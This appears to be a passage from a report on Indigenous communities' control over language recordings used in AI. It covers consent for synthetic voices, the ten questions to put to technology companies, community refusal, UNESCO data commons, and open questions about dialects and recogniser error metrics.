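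The Library of Congress holds wax cylinder recordings from 1890 of the Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America. The tribe has attached Traditional Knowledge labels to them, which are digital tags that show where a recording comes from and on what conditions people may hear or use it. Kukutai explains that the labels aren't legally enforceable but help institutions that want to do the right thing. A related label covers material in which several communities have rights. A program that collects audio from the web can ignore all these labels, so a recording has to be offline or behind a login to be restricted in practice. Pine and colleagues likewise advise communities to publish terms of use, add protection against scraping and consider closing some collections to the public.

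A chatbot trained without sacred material will cover less of the language, since ceremonies and old songs may contain words and constructions that occur nowhere else. Most communities would probably accept that, because a chatbot trained on this material could recite a healer's song to anyone who asks.

Recordings of speakers who have since died raise a different problem. An elder who spoke to a linguist in 1975 may have gladly agreed to have the tape archived, but nobody could have explained then that a computer might one day use it to say new sentences in the elder's voice. The consent was free and prior, but it was not informed consent to a synthetic voice. Data protection law is unlikely to help. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover the dead, though member states may make their own rules.

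Te Taka Keegan said that a living speaker's family, subtribe and tribe all have a say. The same people could decide for someone who has died, but they may disagree. A grandchild might love to hear the voice again while a sister finds the idea unbearable. Since nobody can ask the speaker, it seems right to let a close relative's objection stop a synthetic voice. Training a speech recogniser on the same tape needs fewer safeguards because the recogniser doesn't imitate anyone.

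Future recording projects can avoid much of this trouble by using a consent form with separate questions about keeping the recording, letting the public hear it, training a speech recogniser on it, building a synthetic voice from it, and using that voice after the speaker's death. Many people would agree to some of these uses but not others.

### Ten questions for a company

The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its partners ended their June 2026 statement with ten questions that a community can put to a technology company. In shortened form, they are:

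1. What is the technology for, and how will you get consent before you build it and afterwards?
2. Where does your training data come from, including anything you treat as public domain?
3. Whom do you consult while developing a model?
4. Do your policies follow OCAP, CARE and FAIR?
5. Do you have long-term relationships with the communities?
6. Which qualified speakers check the model before release, and how do you know they have a mandate?
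7. Who takes part in weighing the risks against the benefits?
8. How do you keep bad models from reaching the public, and what do you do when a community objects?
9. How do communities share in the benefits?
10. What have you done for Indigenous languages so far, and why?

The ten questions set no standard for an acceptable answer, so a company skilled at public relations could answer them all without committing itself to anything. A community will learn more if it also asks for documents, such as the list of sources, a blank consent form and the names of the organisations that reviewed the model. The second question is probably the hardest to evade. Material can be in the public domain because its copyright has expired, or because the collector never considered the speaker an author, and a community may still have strong feelings about it.

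The FAIR principles encourage people to make data reusable, while the OCAP principles let a First Nation refuse to. A company could satisfy one set by breaching the other, so a community should say which takes priority.

The sixth question combines fluency and mandate, which can belong to different people. A fluent elder can spot a wrong verb but may have no authority to approve a release, while an elected councillor may have that authority but be unable to read the output. A company therefore needs separate approvals for the language and the release.

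Pine and colleagues want the community to own the data and models outright, and to decide how anyone uses or distributes synthetic audio. Few large companies would accept these terms for a general chatbot, which mixes hundreds of languages in one model, but the terms are realistic for a separate speech recogniser or synthetic voice. Pine and colleagues also advise communities not to rush into partnerships and to decide first what they want the technology for.

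### Saying no

A community may decide that it wants no tool at all. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) sets out the views of Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist from southern Mexico. She calls languages "cognitive territories" because people think, argue and dream in them, and sees the systematic violation of linguistic rights as a way of dispossessing people of that territory. She questions whether AI is necessary, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes, and thinks communities should answer that question.

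Aguilar Gil complains that states encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for hospitals, courts or public offices. In a column for *El País* in October 2026, she wrote that if digital technology were a collective good with fair access for all, nobody would dispute that Indigenous languages belong in AI. She objects to a world in which "we repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system", not to technology itself. She admits that it is hard to resist such a world without sliding into a purism that paralyses everyone.

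Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, argues that people can come to believe a language is safe once an AI system has learned it, and then neglect to pass it on to children. He also sees little point in having the language in a system whose code belongs to someone else.

Speakers can also benefit when machines don't understand their language. Kiado Cruz, a Zapotec communicator and researcher, once spoke his language to an AI assistant, which replied that it didn't understand. That would be a serious failure in a hospital, but it might be a relief in a village assembly that uses its own language partly for privacy. Te Hiku's licence has to forbid surveillance because the station's speech recogniser works.

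A community's refusal to work with a company is hard to enforce. It doesn't remove text that is already on the web or stop a nurse or a teenager from typing the language into a chatbot. It also raises the question of mandate again, since the people who refuse may not be the ones who need a form translated. And the community gives up the chance to correct what the company's model writes, so a model that already produces poor Ayuujk from scraped text will probably go on doing so.

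Those are reasons to make refusals specific. A community could accept a recogniser for its archive and refuse a synthetic voice, or refuse everything for five years and then reconsider. Asking the community before building matters most. In May 2026, fifteen activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol met in southern Mexico to discuss whether and how to engage with AI. A UNESCO session on AI and living heritage in October covered how communities had taken part in designing applications that already existed.

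### UNESCO and the data commons

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, promoted data commons in 2026. In a data commons, a community decides collectively who may see and use its data, under rules meant to return the benefits to its members. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* announces a programme that UNESCO runs with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group in New York. A panel of Indigenous experts chooses five or six teams to receive six months of training and mentoring. An open contest the year before drew more than 175 proposals, many of them promising but not ready for funding.

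The programme helps teams write proposals but doesn't create any commons itself, so its effect will depend on whether others fund the proposals. In September the three partners also met in New York with Indigenous leaders, companies and foundations. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports calls at the meeting for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design, but points out that neither the meeting nor the programme binds anyone. It also questions the role of Microsoft, which takes part alongside the communities that should be setting the terms.

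Microsoft's presence is awkward, given its history with the Mapuche, but the company may be more likely to honour rules it helped to write. The greater risk is that funders come to expect one model of a commons. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, summarises a GovLab webinar where speakers warned that governance arrangements can become a tool of pressure from above. A people that makes decisions in assemblies might end up appointing a board because the application template includes one. Marivate adds that such arrangements take a lot of time and trust, which makes it slower to build anything.

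### What ownership leaves open

A data commons, like a licence, determines who may use recordings, but whoever builds something with them still chooses the dialect and spelling. A Mapuche data commons could follow all the OCAP and CARE principles, and developers using it would still have to choose between the Ragileo and Azümchefe alphabets. Article 13 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples a right to their writing systems, but it doesn't cover how to choose between them when a people has several.

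Under Esethu, income from licensing the isiXhosa recordings goes back into the dataset, but much remains to be decided, including how to judge a recogniser's errors. isiXhosa has click consonants, and an ordinary word error rate gives no special weight to a lost click, even if it changes the meaning. Cunningham and colleagues want audits to count click errors separately and let community members judge how serious each one is. They make a similar case for tones in Yorùbá, where pitch can distinguish one word from another. The 4.6% improvement doesn't show whether the recogniser got better at clicks. The speakers were also reading aloud, so the recogniser learned the words of a written text, which may not be the ones people use at home.

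Control over data can even make it harder for speakers of another dialect to build their own tool. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the station's transcription service, people who upload recordings remain guardians of them but may not use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. The rule makes sense as a defence against large companies. Read literally, though, it also means that a Ngāi Tahu group in the south would need separate permission from Te Hiku, in the north, to train a recogniser for its own dialect on the transcripts. Te Hiku would probably be sympathetic to such a request.

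Ownership gives a community bargaining power. An owner can refuse to license recordings unless the product names its dialect, passes a review by local speakers or offers a second spelling. Te Hiku could require any company that used its data to label the resulting voice as northern. None of the four sets of terms makes such conditions standard, and an owner that wanted to add them would first need its members to agree on what to demand.
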